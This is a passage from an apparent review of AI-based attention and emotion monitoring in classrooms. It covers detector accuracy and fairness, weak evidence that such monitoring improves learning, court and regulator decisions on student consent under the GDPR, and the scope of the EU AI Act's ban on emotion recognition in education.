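*EduGage* (2026), a collection of sensor recordings from people learning by video, reports that a mind-wandering detector in an earlier high-school classroom experiment had an F1 of 59% when researchers ran it on recordings afterwards and 40% when it ran live, compared with 24% for chance. Both tests involved the same type of students and setting, so live use alone seems to have removed more than half of the detector's advantage over chance.

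Webcam detectors also did somewhat worse in classrooms. In an experiment that Bühler and colleagues summarise, a face-based detector had an F1 of 0.478 in the laboratory and 0.414 in a classroom where pupils worked with tutoring software. Eye trackers did better than simple facial measurements in the same type of classroom, with an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49 against about 0.3, but a school would need a tracker at every desk.

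Software can be much more accurate when it has been trained on recordings of the same students it monitors. Bodonhelyi and colleagues re-examined a set of brain-wave recordings from 14 people watching educational videos. The original researchers had trained and tested their software on the same people and reported an AUC of 87.6%. In the re-examination, the best classifier reached 59.1% on people it had not been trained on. These recordings came from electrodes on the scalp, not cameras, but software that reads faces may have the same problem. To get the higher accuracy, a school would first have to collect labelled recordings of every student, which means interrupting each of them many times to ask what they were thinking about.

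### Why classrooms are difficult

Some students are too far from the camera or too well hidden for the software to judge. In the Virginia Tech pilot, the software often classified a student's posture as "unknown" because something blocked the view or because it could not locate the student's joints with enough confidence. Platt and colleagues describe the high rate of unknowns as a limitation they are working on. If a system leaves these students out, the class average covers only the students it can classify, and if it counts them as inattentive, it penalises them for where they sit.

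PriorNet, the engagement model from the previous section, handles missing faces more carefully. When Vedernikov's software finds no face in a video frame, it inserts a black image, and the model learns from the training data whether missing faces go with low engagement, rather than assuming they do. But a student whose face disappears from a webcam recording has usually turned away or left, so the model may learn to link missing faces with low engagement. That link may not hold in a classroom, where the student may be sitting behind someone taller.

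Poor light can also make the systems less accurate. Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, tested an emotion recognition system for university students in Ecuador. Its median precision was about 0.88 in good light and 0.75 in poor light. The researchers who recorded the Korean students at home had to discard a large amount of data, partly because the rooms were too dark. Scores on the remaining clips therefore don't measure how well a system works on students in dark parts of a classroom, whom a school cannot leave out.

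Software can also become less accurate when the task changes. Reading produces a very specific pattern of eye movements, so a gaze detector trained on readers may fail when the same students watch a lecture. For this reason, Bühler and colleagues analysed faces rather than gaze.

They also expected culture to cause difficulty, because psychologists disagree about whether people in East Asia and the West make the same expressions. The detector nevertheless did as well on the Korean recordings as software that other researchers had trained on them. This is encouraging, but 15 students are too few to show that it works equally well in both countries. All of them were university students, so the result is also a poor guide to how well it would work on schoolchildren.

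### Differences between groups

A system can work for some students and hardly at all for others, which an average score doesn't show. On the Korean recordings, the version of the detector with the best average precision scored 0.333 for women, where chance was 0.18, and 0.199 for the seven men, where chance was 0.16. Women made up 59% of the laboratory group and reported more mind wandering, so the software had more examples from women to learn from. Bühler and colleagues think this explains at least part of the difference.

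*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, September 2026) reports a test of whether developers can remove such differences through training. The researchers used a public dataset of 57 students in real lessons, with video of each student's face and data from a smartwatch. Experts had rated each student's attention every second from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the software on data from 39 students, tuned it on nine others and tested it on the last nine.

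On these nine, the best model was off by 0.283 points on average, compared with 0.312 for always predicting the average training score. Predictions from the smartwatch data alone were no better than always predicting the average, and adding the data to the video helped only slightly.

Fragkiadakis and colleagues then changed the training objective by adding a penalty for the difference between the largest and smallest group average errors. They trained one model to reduce the gap between men and women and another to reduce the gap among four age groups. The figures in the table are averages over ten training runs, in points on the five-point scale.

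| Correction | Students | Average error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Nine used for tuning | 0.289 → 0.292 | 0.020 → 0.005 |
| Men and women | Nine new students | 0.283 → 0.288 | 0.015 → 0.022 |
| Age groups | Nine used for tuning | 0.289 → 0.292 | 0.105 → 0.093 |
| Age groups | Nine new students | 0.283 → 0.292 | 0.126 → 0.150 |

The correction narrowed the gaps among students whose data were used to tune it but widened them among new students. It lowered accuracy by 0.005 points when applied for sex and 0.009 when applied for age. The model had been only 0.029 points better than always giving the same answer, so the correction removed about a sixth of that advantage for sex and just under a third for age.

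The correction's effect on accuracy is also uncertain. Fragkiadakis and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students, and this time the corrected models were slightly more accurate on new students on average. The sex and age gaps for new students still widened in most divisions, narrowing in only three of the ten for sex and two for age.

The sample is too small to show much about any group. The test set had three men and only one person in the oldest age group, so one unusual student could change the result. Software guessed the students' sex and age from their faces. It classified about 95% of them as white, so Fragkiadakis and colleagues left ethnicity out.

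Evidence on skin tone comes from other research. In the gaze study described earlier, all five models had their largest errors on people labelled African American. Fragkiadakis and colleagues also cite research on facial expressions in which the most accurate models still produced very different results for different groups. A system with a better overall score is therefore not necessarily fairer.

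Fairness also depends on what developers try to equalise. According to Fragkiadakis and colleagues, an earlier project on DAiSEE made the distribution of engagement scores more similar for men and women. That stops a system from rating one sex lower overall, but the system can still misjudge individuals of that sex more often. Equalising the scores would also be a mistake if men and women in a particular class really did differ in engagement.

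The scoring rule can be unfair to disabled students even when the software reads the image perfectly. One prompt that Goyal and colleagues gave to vision-language models listed "looking away from the screen, yawning" as examples of distraction and "maintaining eye contact" as a sign of attention. An autistic or visually impaired student who looks elsewhere while following the lesson would get a low rating under that rule. A more capable model would apply the rule more consistently, so it would underrate these students more often.

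### Claims that monitoring improves learning

A system with many errors could still be worth having if students learned more. Gutiérrez and colleagues report better student results with a system that runs in Moodle, an online learning platform that many universities use. It estimates emotions from faces, voices and written work, sends students encouragement or advice, and gives teachers reports on the emotions in their classes. After its introduction, the average participation score rose from 67.5% to 77.6% and the average course result from 71.2% to 79.7%. The increases of 15% and 12% that Gutiérrez and colleagues report are relative, equal to 10.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

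These averages compare one semester before the system was introduced with one semester after. There was no control group of similar students who took the same courses at the same time without the system. Grades can rise between two semesters because an exam was easier, a different lecturer marked it or a stronger group enrolled. It is also unclear whether the same students appear in both semesters. The study had 150 participants, but only 58 students and seven teachers took part in the field validation, and it is unclear which group the averages cover.

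The size of the improvement is a reason for doubt. Before the system was introduced, course results had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so a rise of 8.5 points would move a student from the middle of the class to about the top eighth. Few changes to teaching have effects that large. Gutiérrez and colleagues also found the system less reliable at recognizing anxiety and frustration, so it would be surprising if reading emotions had produced the gain.

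Even if the system did cause the improvement, emotion recognition may not have been the reason. Teachers used its stress reports to adjust workloads during mid-term exams, and lighter work can raise grades without students learning more. The participation score counts forum posts, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, all on the platform where the system sends its messages. Regular encouraging messages might have had the same effect even if sent at random.

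Gutiérrez and colleagues also report that students whom the system classified as motivated had an average grade of 85%, compared with 65% for those it classified as frustrated. But the link between emotions and grades is partly circular, because the system checks its emotion estimates against later participation and grades and alerts administrators to large discrepancies so that they can adjust the system. Low grades may also cause frustration.

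Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, describe a similar system that notifies instructors and sends students recommendations. They report 93.3% accuracy in recognising emotions, about three times as much interaction between students in 30 minutes, and a "9.97% performance improvement". The abstract omits the number of students, the basis for comparison and the length of the study. It also does not specify whether "performance" means the students' results or the software's, so the 9.97% figure cannot support a claim about learning.

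A threefold rise in interaction within half an hour might just be a novelty effect. People often put in more effort when something is new or when they know researchers are watching, and the extra effort fades as they get used to it. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured a whole semester, which is better, but it was still the first one with the system.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for software that responds to mind wandering. Bühler and colleagues summarise experiments in which an eye tracker detected mind wandering while people read on a computer, and feedback from the program reduced the harm mind wandering did to their comprehension. In another study, tutoring software repeated material or asked questions when it detected mind wandering, which in some cases helped students with little prior knowledge remember more. All these experiments measured short-term effects.

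These programs do not need to be right every time, because a student who rereads a paragraph unnecessarily after a wrong guess loses only a few seconds. Bühler and colleagues recommend such uses for detectors with many false alarms, for example suggesting at the end which passages to review. They say the aim should be to help learners regulate their own study, not to monitor or assess them.

### What a convincing trial would need

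A trial could isolate the effect of monitoring by randomly assigning classes to groups. One group would use the full system. Another would get the same teacher training and the same messages, but the messages would be sent at moments chosen without any detection. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would be due to the messages, and the cameras would be unnecessary. Students in a third group could answer a short question about how well they were following the lesson, which is the cheapest alternative.

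The trial would also need many classes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect in education, researchers would need about 390 students in each group if they could assign students individually. But they would have to assign whole classes, because a teacher who sees the reports changes the lesson for everyone. If each class has 25 students and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, each group would need about 1,330 students, or 53 classes.

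The main result should be students' scores on a test chosen in advance and marked by people who cannot see the system's output. The trial should last at least a year, so that the novelty wears off, and the researchers should test the students again some months later. They should count wrong flags in ordinary lessons, separately for different groups of students, and ask whether being watched made students anxious or less willing to speak. They would have to report how many students refused to take part, since those who agree may differ from the rest.

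Neither Gutiérrez and colleagues nor Jie and Li report a trial of this kind. The mind-wandering experiments come closer because they tested a specific response to a specific signal, but they were short. In 2024, Bühler and colleagues called for research into whether such interventions improve long-term learning, and whether frequent or mistaken interventions hinder it. In 2026, Bodonhelyi and colleagues still described the relationship between automatically detected mind wandering and comprehension as largely unexplored.

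## Privacy and whether students can consent

A school in the EU can rely on students' consent to process their data only if the students were free to refuse. Regulators and courts have rejected the consent that several European schools and universities obtained. At Nanjing University, students complained that nobody had asked for their consent.

### What schools collect and keep

A monitoring system can give a school three kinds of data: the recording, the measurements that software takes from it, and the states it infers from those measurements. Exam software also collects data without the camera. Bocconi University in Milan used a program called Respondus for remote exams during the pandemic. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, the program photographed each student and an identity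 document, filmed the exam, and logged when the face changed or disappeared, which keys the student pressed, how they answered each question and how long they took. It turned these data into warning flags and a priority for review, and a professor then judged whether the student had done anything improper.

How long a school may keep such data depends on what it needs them for. In 2024 eCampus, an Italian online university, used face recognition to check that the 400 to 500 people in each online class of a teacher-training course were present. It first planned to keep their photographs and identity documents for up to 12 months, to cover a course of five or six months and another six months for queries and disputes. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), the Italian data protection authority called this too long. It said the university had no reason to keep the pictures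 after the course if the software had confirmed a student's identity, and that if it had not, a member of staff could look at the student and settle the question. The authority made the same objection to a later version, which kept the photographs from failed checks until the oral exam. The University of Milan's *Short information on personal data processing for users of remote exam systems* (2021) limits storage of exam recordings to 30 days, unless staff are examining a breach or an excluded student asks for a check.

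Universities also differ in who can access the data. At eCampus, the lecturer started each check but never saw the results, which went to the university. Milan's 2021 notice lets the university share data with outside developers, conferencing platforms and support companies. A later notice, University of Milan (2023), lets support technicians connect to a student's computer only if the student agrees.

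A label such as "bored" needs more protection than a recorded fact because the student has no good way to dispute it. Anyone can replay the video to check whether she left the frame at 10:05, but it can't settle whether she was bored then because it only shows her face. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that inferences about feelings may be personal data, and that a school would find it very hard to defend their accuracy because nobody can verify an inner state. A student has the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but her only evidence against such a label is her own word.

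Deleting the video early usually protects students, but it can make a wrong label harder to challenge. The Virginia Tech system deletes its video after extracting coordinates. If a school did the same but kept the labels, a student could not even show that the software had confused her with a neighbour. The school could avoid this by deleting the labels too, and would lose little if only the lecturer used them, and only for that week's teaching.

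### Acting attentive for the camera

Students who know what a camera scores have a reason to change their behaviour to score well. In the Chinese cases, the most detailed account of changed behaviour comes from a teacher, Han Yanyan, who dropped her jokes and told her students to look up. Her instruction alone would raise the heads-up rate without anyone learning more. The university that advertised a 14% rise in attention may have measured a similar change in behaviour.

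Students can easily fake most of what a camera measures, and software recognizes posed expressions best. If a class performs for the camera, its scores could rise and its data could become more consistent, so the system would appear to work better while giving the teacher less useful information.

Acting may also interfere with learning. A student who knows that the system counts looking away to think as inattention may force herself to keep looking at the board, and find the question harder. A confused student may hide her confusion, the signal developers most want teachers to see. Students have more reason to act if the score affects their marks than if the lecturer only uses it to decide when to repeat a point.

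These effects are plausible, but individual accounts cannot show how large they are. *Emotion AI in the Classroom* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Movahhedi and Bahonar, 2025) lists the effect on students' mental health among the ethical problems of constant monitoring, but it is a conceptual paper without measurements. Researchers could measure the effect by telling some classes that a camera was scoring their attention and others that it was only recording the lecture. If the classes that were told about the scoring had higher attention scores but did no better on a later test, the students would probably have been acting.

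### The conditions for valid consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. For a student in front of a camera, the conditions are roughly these:

- **Freely given:** she has a real choice and suffers no disadvantage if she refuses.
- **Specific:** she agrees to a particular purpose, and separately to any other.
- **Informed:** she knows at least who is responsible for the data and what they will use them for.
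- **Unambiguous:** she does something to show agreement, such as signing or ticking a box. Silence does not count.
- **Withdrawable:** she can change her mind at any time, as easily as she agreed.

For the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strongly, consent must also be explicit.

The school and university decisions below concern face recognition, exam monitoring and, in one case, staff fingerprints, not emotion recognition. Their reasoning about consent would still apply to emotion recognition, because it rests mainly on the school's power over the person whose consent it seeks. However, consent cannot lift the AI Act's ban.

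### When refusing means losing a seat

eCampus told participants in its privacy notice that they could not attend lessons without consenting to face recognition. The university argued that the choice was still free, because other institutions taught the same course in person. Garante Privacy rejected this argument, citing guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national authorities. If a rival's offer could make consent free, a student's freedom would depend on what other providers happened to sell and on whether she thought their courses equivalent. The authority also pointed out that consent is unlikely to be free when an institution with a public task has much more power than the person it is asking.

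Bocconi let students who refused arrange with the professor to sit the exam in person. Portolano Cavallo explains that the Italian authority found this alternative insufficient too, because it exposed students to a health risk during the pandemic and might make them fear negative consequences.

The Valencian International University in Spain gave students no alternative to its software for online exams. ANECA, the Spanish agency that accredits degrees, quotes the data protection authority's conclusion that the students' consent was therefore invalid in its notice *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026). The two fines listed in the notice add up to €650,000, not the €750,000 in its title. MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025) also gives the lower total. ANECA now requires universities to comply with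 the authority's criteria to be accredited.

Students made similar complaints about UNIR, another Spanish online university. Some objected that students with a risk profile could not sit the exam in person, according to a file of the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD. Others did not want to install software that could access computers holding their banking apps, private messages and passwords.

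In two earlier cases, the main problem was the school's authority over its pupils. In one, Anderstorps upper secondary school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tested face recognition for a few weeks to record the attendance of 22 students. Taking attendance normally took ten minutes per class, and the school board expected to save 17,280 hours of work a year by making the system standard (IAPP, *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*). The students and their parents had agreed, according to Hunton's *Swedish Data Protection Authority Issues First Fine Under GDPR*. Sweden's data protection authority still held that consent was not a valid basis "given the clear imbalance" between the student and the school board (IMY, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019). The authority also found that the school had processed more data than it needed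 to take attendance.

A French regional council planned to test face recognition at the entrances of high schools. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net sued, together with a human rights league, a parents' federation and a teachers' union, and the court ruled against the region in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). According to AFP's *La justice interdit la reconnaissance faciale dans des lycées* (2020), the court held that pupils cannot give free and informed consent to the collection of their data because they are under the school's authority.

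These decisions do not settle whether consent would be valid if students had a good alternative. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the Spanish authority once accepted face recognition in online exams if students could choose to sit them in person, but it changed its criteria in November 2023. The Italian authority is stricter. In 2025 it fined a high school in Tropea for using fingerprints to record the attendance of administrative staff. The school used the system only for workers who had consented and did not want the ordinary check. The authority still considered their consent invalid because employers have more power than employees, according to the EDPB's *Biometrics for attendance recording. The Italian SA fines a high school*.

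If an Italian school cannot rely on the consent of adult employees who preferred the new system, it can hardly rely on the consent of students, whom it also grades. Elsewhere in the EU, a school might have a better argument for relying on consent if it offered students an equal alternative. That is easier to do at an entrance gate, where a pupil can show a badge instead, than with a camera that films a lesson she has to attend.

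### One refusal in a class of thirty

If a school relies on consent as its legal basis for filming a whole room, it needs consent from everyone in the room. If each student in a class of 30 is 98% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If each is 95% likely to agree, it is 21%. A school that films many classes will almost certainly have a student who refuses. The last student to hold out knows that she is deciding for everyone, and that pressure makes any consent she then gives less free.

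If one student refuses, the school could try to keep her out of the analysis. Software that blanks her out automatically has to identify her face, so it would need a face template of the person who refused. Staff could instead mask a fixed part of the image and have her sit there, but this would show the teacher and her classmates that she refused, and it would fail as soon as she moved to another table for group work. In an online lesson, she can leave her webcam off, provided that the teacher does not count her as absent or inattentive.

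Withdrawing consent during a term raises the same problem. A student must be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed, so if she consented with one click, the school cannot make her meet the dean to withdraw. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, but a school that relied only on her consent would normally have to delete the data it still held about her. It can delete a recording, but removing her from a class average will not undo what the teacher has already done in response to it. If the school has used her face to train its software, removing her influence may require retraining it. A student who withdraws just after a low attention score may also draw attention to the score.

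A consent form can also fail because it covers too much. EmoSense, the Singapore project, is meant to show teachers how a class feels and to help them find pupils who repeatedly report anxiety. The GDPR would probably treat these as two purposes, so agreeing to the first would not cover the second. Similarly, agreeing to a camera that takes attendance would probably not cover using it later to count raised heads.

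For their consent to be informed, students need to know more than that a camera is present. The Italian authority objected, among other things, that Bocconi's privacy notice was unclear about how long it kept the data and about transfers to the United States. Even a notice that covered these points could mislead students by quoting an overall accuracy figure. A student who reads that a system is 90% accurate may not realise that half of its flags could be wrong.

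### When a parent signs

A parent's consent does not change the school's power over the child. In Skellefteå, both students and parents had agreed, but the authority still found the consent invalid. Parents may also hesitate to refuse if they think refusing could affect how teachers treat their child.

Schools can also leave consent to parents when the decision belongs to the pupil. Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, with about 1,200 students aged 11 to 18, replaced its fingerprint system for canteen payments with face recognition in March 2023. It sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, according to ITV News' *Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally* (2024), and treated everyone else as having agreed. The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), a formal warning from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that this could not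 be valid consent because consent requires an affirmative act. Most of the students were also competent to decide for themselves, so letting parents opt out for them took away the students' rights.

The school then asked the students for explicit opt-in consent, and the ICO welcomed the change. The ICO had objected to how the school obtained consent, whereas the Swedish and French rulings cast doubt on whether a school can obtain it at all. The ICO had also told North Ayrshire Council in Scotland that face recognition in nine school canteens had probably broken data protection law.

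There is no single age at which a child can consent to a classroom camera. For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR sets the age at 16 and lets countries lower it to 13. France chose 15, and below that age the person with parental authority has to agree, as the law firm Lexing (2019) notes in a comment on face recognition in schools. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires a parent's written consent for automated biometric recognition in schools. The child can refuse even if a parent has consented, but has to tell the school.

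### Other legal grounds

Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A school could also claim that the processing is necessary for a legal obligation, a contract, a task in the public interest or its own legitimate interests. If the data belong to a special category, the school also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9.

The public-interest basis suits ordinary school work best, and the University of Milan relies on it for its recorded exams. In the eCampus case, Garante Privacy held that any university, public or private, that awards a legally recognised qualification must rely on a legal obligation or a public task and cannot use consent instead. To process biometric data on either basis, the university needs a law that expressly provides for it. eCampus could cite only accreditation guidelines under which universities must verify that online students attended, and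 these did not mention biometrics. According to Garante Privacy, two courts have confirmed this reasoning from the Bocconi case, the Corte di Cassazione (Italy's highest civil court) in May 2024 and the Milan court in November 2025.

The school also has to show that it needs the system. The French data protection authority considered the high-school trial neither necessary nor proportionate for making entrances smoother and safer, according to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative court*. The Marseille court found that the region had not shown a public interest in replacing ordinary badge checks. The Spanish authority concluded that universities' need for face recognition in online exams does not clearly outweigh the privacy risks, according to Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams*. The need for emotion recognition would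 be harder to show, because a teacher can ask students whether they are following and there is little evidence that the software helps them learn.

The Open University of Catalonia used face recognition to check the identity of 31,501 students during online exams between January and May 2022, and marked students "Not presented" if they did not register. It did not rely on consent because it recognised that regulators might not regard it as freely given. Instead, it argued that checking identity was part of its contract with students and that it had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. The university exempted some disabled students and let others apply for a manual check, according to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolution of sanctioning procedure no. PS 41/2022*. The manual check weakens the argument that face recognition was necessary, although checking tens of thousands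 of students by hand would have been much slower. The authority's investigator proposed a fine.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis when carrying out their public tasks, so a state school could not use that basis for monitoring lessons. A private school could try, but it would have to weigh its interest against the students' rights.

Whichever legal basis it chooses, a school has to assess the risks before it starts any high-risk processing. The ICO's formal finding against Chelmer Valley was that it had failed to do this, and the ICO thought an early assessment would have prevented the other mistakes. The Swedish authority also found Skellefteå's assessment inadequate. eCampus first decided that its system posed no high risk, and later produced a spreadsheet with no reliable date or signature.

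| Case | Use of the system | Basis claimed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå, 2019 | Face recognition for attendance | Consent | Fine of 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) | IMY |
| Marseille, 2020 | Face recognition at school entrances | Consent | Court ruled against the trial | AFP |
| Bocconi, 2021 | Analysis of face and behaviour in exams | Consent | Fine of €200,000 and a ban on further processing | Portolano Cavallo |
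| Open University of Catalonia, 2022 | Face recognition in exams | Contract, legitimate interests | Proposed fine of €20,000 | Catalan Data Protection Authority |
| Chelmer Valley, 2024 | Face recognition for canteen payments | Assumed consent | Reprimand | ICO |
| Valencian International University, 2025 | Face recognition in exams | Consent | Fines of €650,000 | ANECA |
| eCampus, 2026 | Face recognition for online attendance | Consent | Fine of €50,000 | Garante Privacy |

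The Bocconi fine later fell to €150,000, according to *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a guide from Constructor, which sells exam monitoring systems. According to the university's 2025 privacy notice, it still holds classroom exams on students' own devices, using a browser that blocks other programs, and its paper exams use no software and require only a name, a student number and an identity card.

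Students can also challenge exam software under anti-discrimination law, where the validity of their consent is not the main issue. *From data subjects to data suspects*, an article on remote proctoring, describes a first preliminary decision on such a challenge in the Netherlands.

### When emotion data fall under Article 9

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data and "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, unless an exception applies. Article 4 defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A photograph or video therefore becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can establish or confirm who someone is.

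Under this definition, programs that analyse the same classroom video can have a different legal status. A program that counts raised heads processes personal data, because the students in the video are identifiable, but it does not work out who they are. A program that takes the roll by face recognition clearly falls under Article 9. The Open University of Catalonia argued that confirming a claimed identity differs from identifying someone in a crowd, but the Catalan authority rejected the distinction because both lead to unique identification.

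The third program labels emotions, and its status is uncertain. It may measure a student's face in great detail without using the measurements to identify her. The school often already knows who she is from her login or the seating plan. Under the wording of the definition, such measurements could be ordinary personal data.

The Hungarian data protection authority's 2022 decision on Budapest Bank supports that reading. The bank used AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not apply Article 9, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. It still found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It required a separate weighing of interests for employees because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The case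 did not involve schools or facial analysis, but students are in a similarly weak position.

The Budapest Bank decision shows that emotion analysis can be unlawful even if it falls outside Article 9 of the GDPR. Whether Article 9 applies still matters, because a school needs only a basis under Article 6 to process ordinary personal data, but for special category data it also needs explicit consent or another exception, such as a law that permits the processing. The AI Act avoids this difficulty because its wider definition of biometric data does not depend on unique identification.

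Italian decisions interpret the GDPR definition of biometric data more broadly. Respondus analysed video of Bocconi students to confirm that the same person stayed in front of the camera, and its maker acknowledged that it created a face template. The authority therefore classed the data as biometric, even though the software did not compare faces with a database. It also classed the software's flags as profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour or reliability, even though a professor made the final decision. The authority's rules for distance teaching forbid exam systems that analyse body movements or keyboard use, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy guarantor*.

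The Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) took a similar approach in the Bocconi case. It held that software processes biometric data if it films and analyses a person's characteristics, highlights unusual behaviour, and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms unique identification, even if a human makes the final check. If other courts adopted this test, a system that attached "distracted" to a clip of a recognisable student might fall under Article 9 even though it never tried to identify her. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that an ordinary video is not biometric data, since most people are recognisable in a clear video of their face.

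An emotion record might also fall under Article 9 as health data if a school kept it for months, showing which students seemed anxious or low, and used it to decide who needed psychological help. The less reliable the labels were, the more students would have a false suggestion of illness on their files.

### Consent in research

Research participants can be in a much better position to consent. A student who answers a poster about an eye-tracking study can decline without losing her place on a course, and the researchers do not mark her work. She sits alone in front of the tracker, so her refusal affects nobody else and the researchers can delete her recording if she changes her mind.

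Calling a project a trial does not ensure that students' consent is freely given. The Skellefteå project was a trial, but the school ran it in the students' own class. A lecturer who recruits from his own course creates a similar problem, even if he promises that refusal will not affect anyone's marks. He can reduce the pressure by having a colleague collect the consent forms and keep the names from him until marks are final, and by offering an equivalent task to anyone who would otherwise miss course credit. Researchers studying ordinary lessons could also have the same person teach a parallel session without cameras and let students choose between the two.

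Consent to take part in a study is separate from the legal basis for processing the data. A university may ask for consent because its ethics committee requires it, but process the data on the basis of public interest under the GDPR. Article 9 also has an exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for participants.

Withdrawing consent becomes difficult once researchers publish a dataset of faces. Other groups download copies, train software on them and sometimes build products, and the original team cannot recall any of these. Recordings of the 112 people in DAiSEE have helped train engagement detectors in several countries. Participants can give informed consent only if they know before recording begins that strangers may use their faces to train systems that judge other students, and that withdrawal may be impossible.

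## What the EU ban on emotion recognition in education covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in education and workplaces. A student's consent does not make the practice lawful in an EU school.

The legislators explained the ban in Recital 44, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not rules themselves. The official wording is on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page. The legislators named limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main scientific weaknesses of emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues tested facial expressions for reliability, specificity and generalisability, among other things. The legislators added that schools and employers have power over the people they monitor, so an intrusive system could lead to unfair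 treatment.

Most of the detail about the ban's limits comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover emotion recognition in paragraphs 239 to 270. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. It adopted the Guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. They are available in 24 languages on the Commission's page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Guidelines do not bind judges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

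The ban applies only if a case meets every condition in the table. Most of the examples follow the Guidelines.

| Condition | Words of the Act | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses the system | "placing on the market", "putting into service for this specific purpose", "use" | A company sells schools a camera that labels pupils as bored | A team builds a detector and tests it on stored recordings |
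| The system infers emotions | "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" | Software concludes that a student is happy | Software detects that she is smiling |
| It uses biometric data | "on the basis of their biometric data" (Article 3(39)) | Software infers frustration from how a student types | Software infers it from the words of her essay |
| It operates in education or at work | "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" | A university requires students to use a language app that reads emotions | Someone uses the same app by choice, outside any institution |
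| No exception applies | "put in place or into the market for medical or safety reasons" | A camera checks students' general wellbeing | A tool helps an autistic student understand other people's emotions |

### Selling, supplying and using a system

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to someone for first use, or starting to use a system one has built oneself. The ban therefore applies both to providers, who develop systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, such as schools, who use them. A university that builds its own boredom detector and runs it in lectures is both a provider and a deployer.

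The Act applies to providers outside the EU that put systems on its market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. So a Chinese manufacturer could not lawfully sell a Polish university a smart classroom that labels students' emotions.

Nanjing University defended its purchase by saying that it did not use some of the functions it had bought. In the EU, that defence might protect the university, since it would not have used the system to infer emotions, but it might not protect the supplier. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that the ban on placing a system on the market applies if the technology can infer emotions. But Recital 44 refers to systems intended for detecting emotions at work or in education, and companies may sell emotion recognition to shops. A supplier could therefore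 argue that it had sold a general product and the university had chosen to install it in lecture halls. The argument would be weak if the supplier had advertised the emotion labels to universities.

A school can also breach the ban with a tool not designed for classrooms. If a teacher uploads a class photo to a chatbot and asks who looks bored, the school is probably using an AI system to infer emotions. According to BioDiritto, under the Guidelines providers of general-purpose systems should add safeguards and restrictions against foreseeable prohibited uses, and deployers should not bypass them. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-4o often refused to judge a student's face, which would be one such safeguard.

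The ban also applies to older equipment in schools. Many high-risk systems already in use must meet the Act's requirements only if their design changes significantly, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, excludes the prohibitions from this exception. The ban therefore covers a camera that labels students' emotions even if the school installed it in 2022.

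### A smile and a happy student

Article 5 mentions only systems that "infer" emotions, while Recital 44 covers systems that identify or infer them. According to the European Commission, software identifies an emotion when it compares a face or voice directly with a pre-programmed emotion, and infers one when it works out the emotion by analysis, for example with a model trained on data. The Commission includes both in the ban, so a developer can't avoid it by replacing a neural network with a fixed rule that a lowered brow means anger.

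Emotion also has a broad meaning under the ban. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* reproduces the legislators' 11 examples, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The list is open-ended, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret emotion widely. Boredom, confusion, frustration and anxiety, which matter more to teachers, are not on the list, but the Commission's examples of banned uses include measuring employees' boredom and detecting students' anxiety. A system that reports an "angry attitude" from someone's face or voice is inferring an emotion, whatever the output is called. The definition in Article 3(39) covers intentions as well, which matters for software that looks for cheating.

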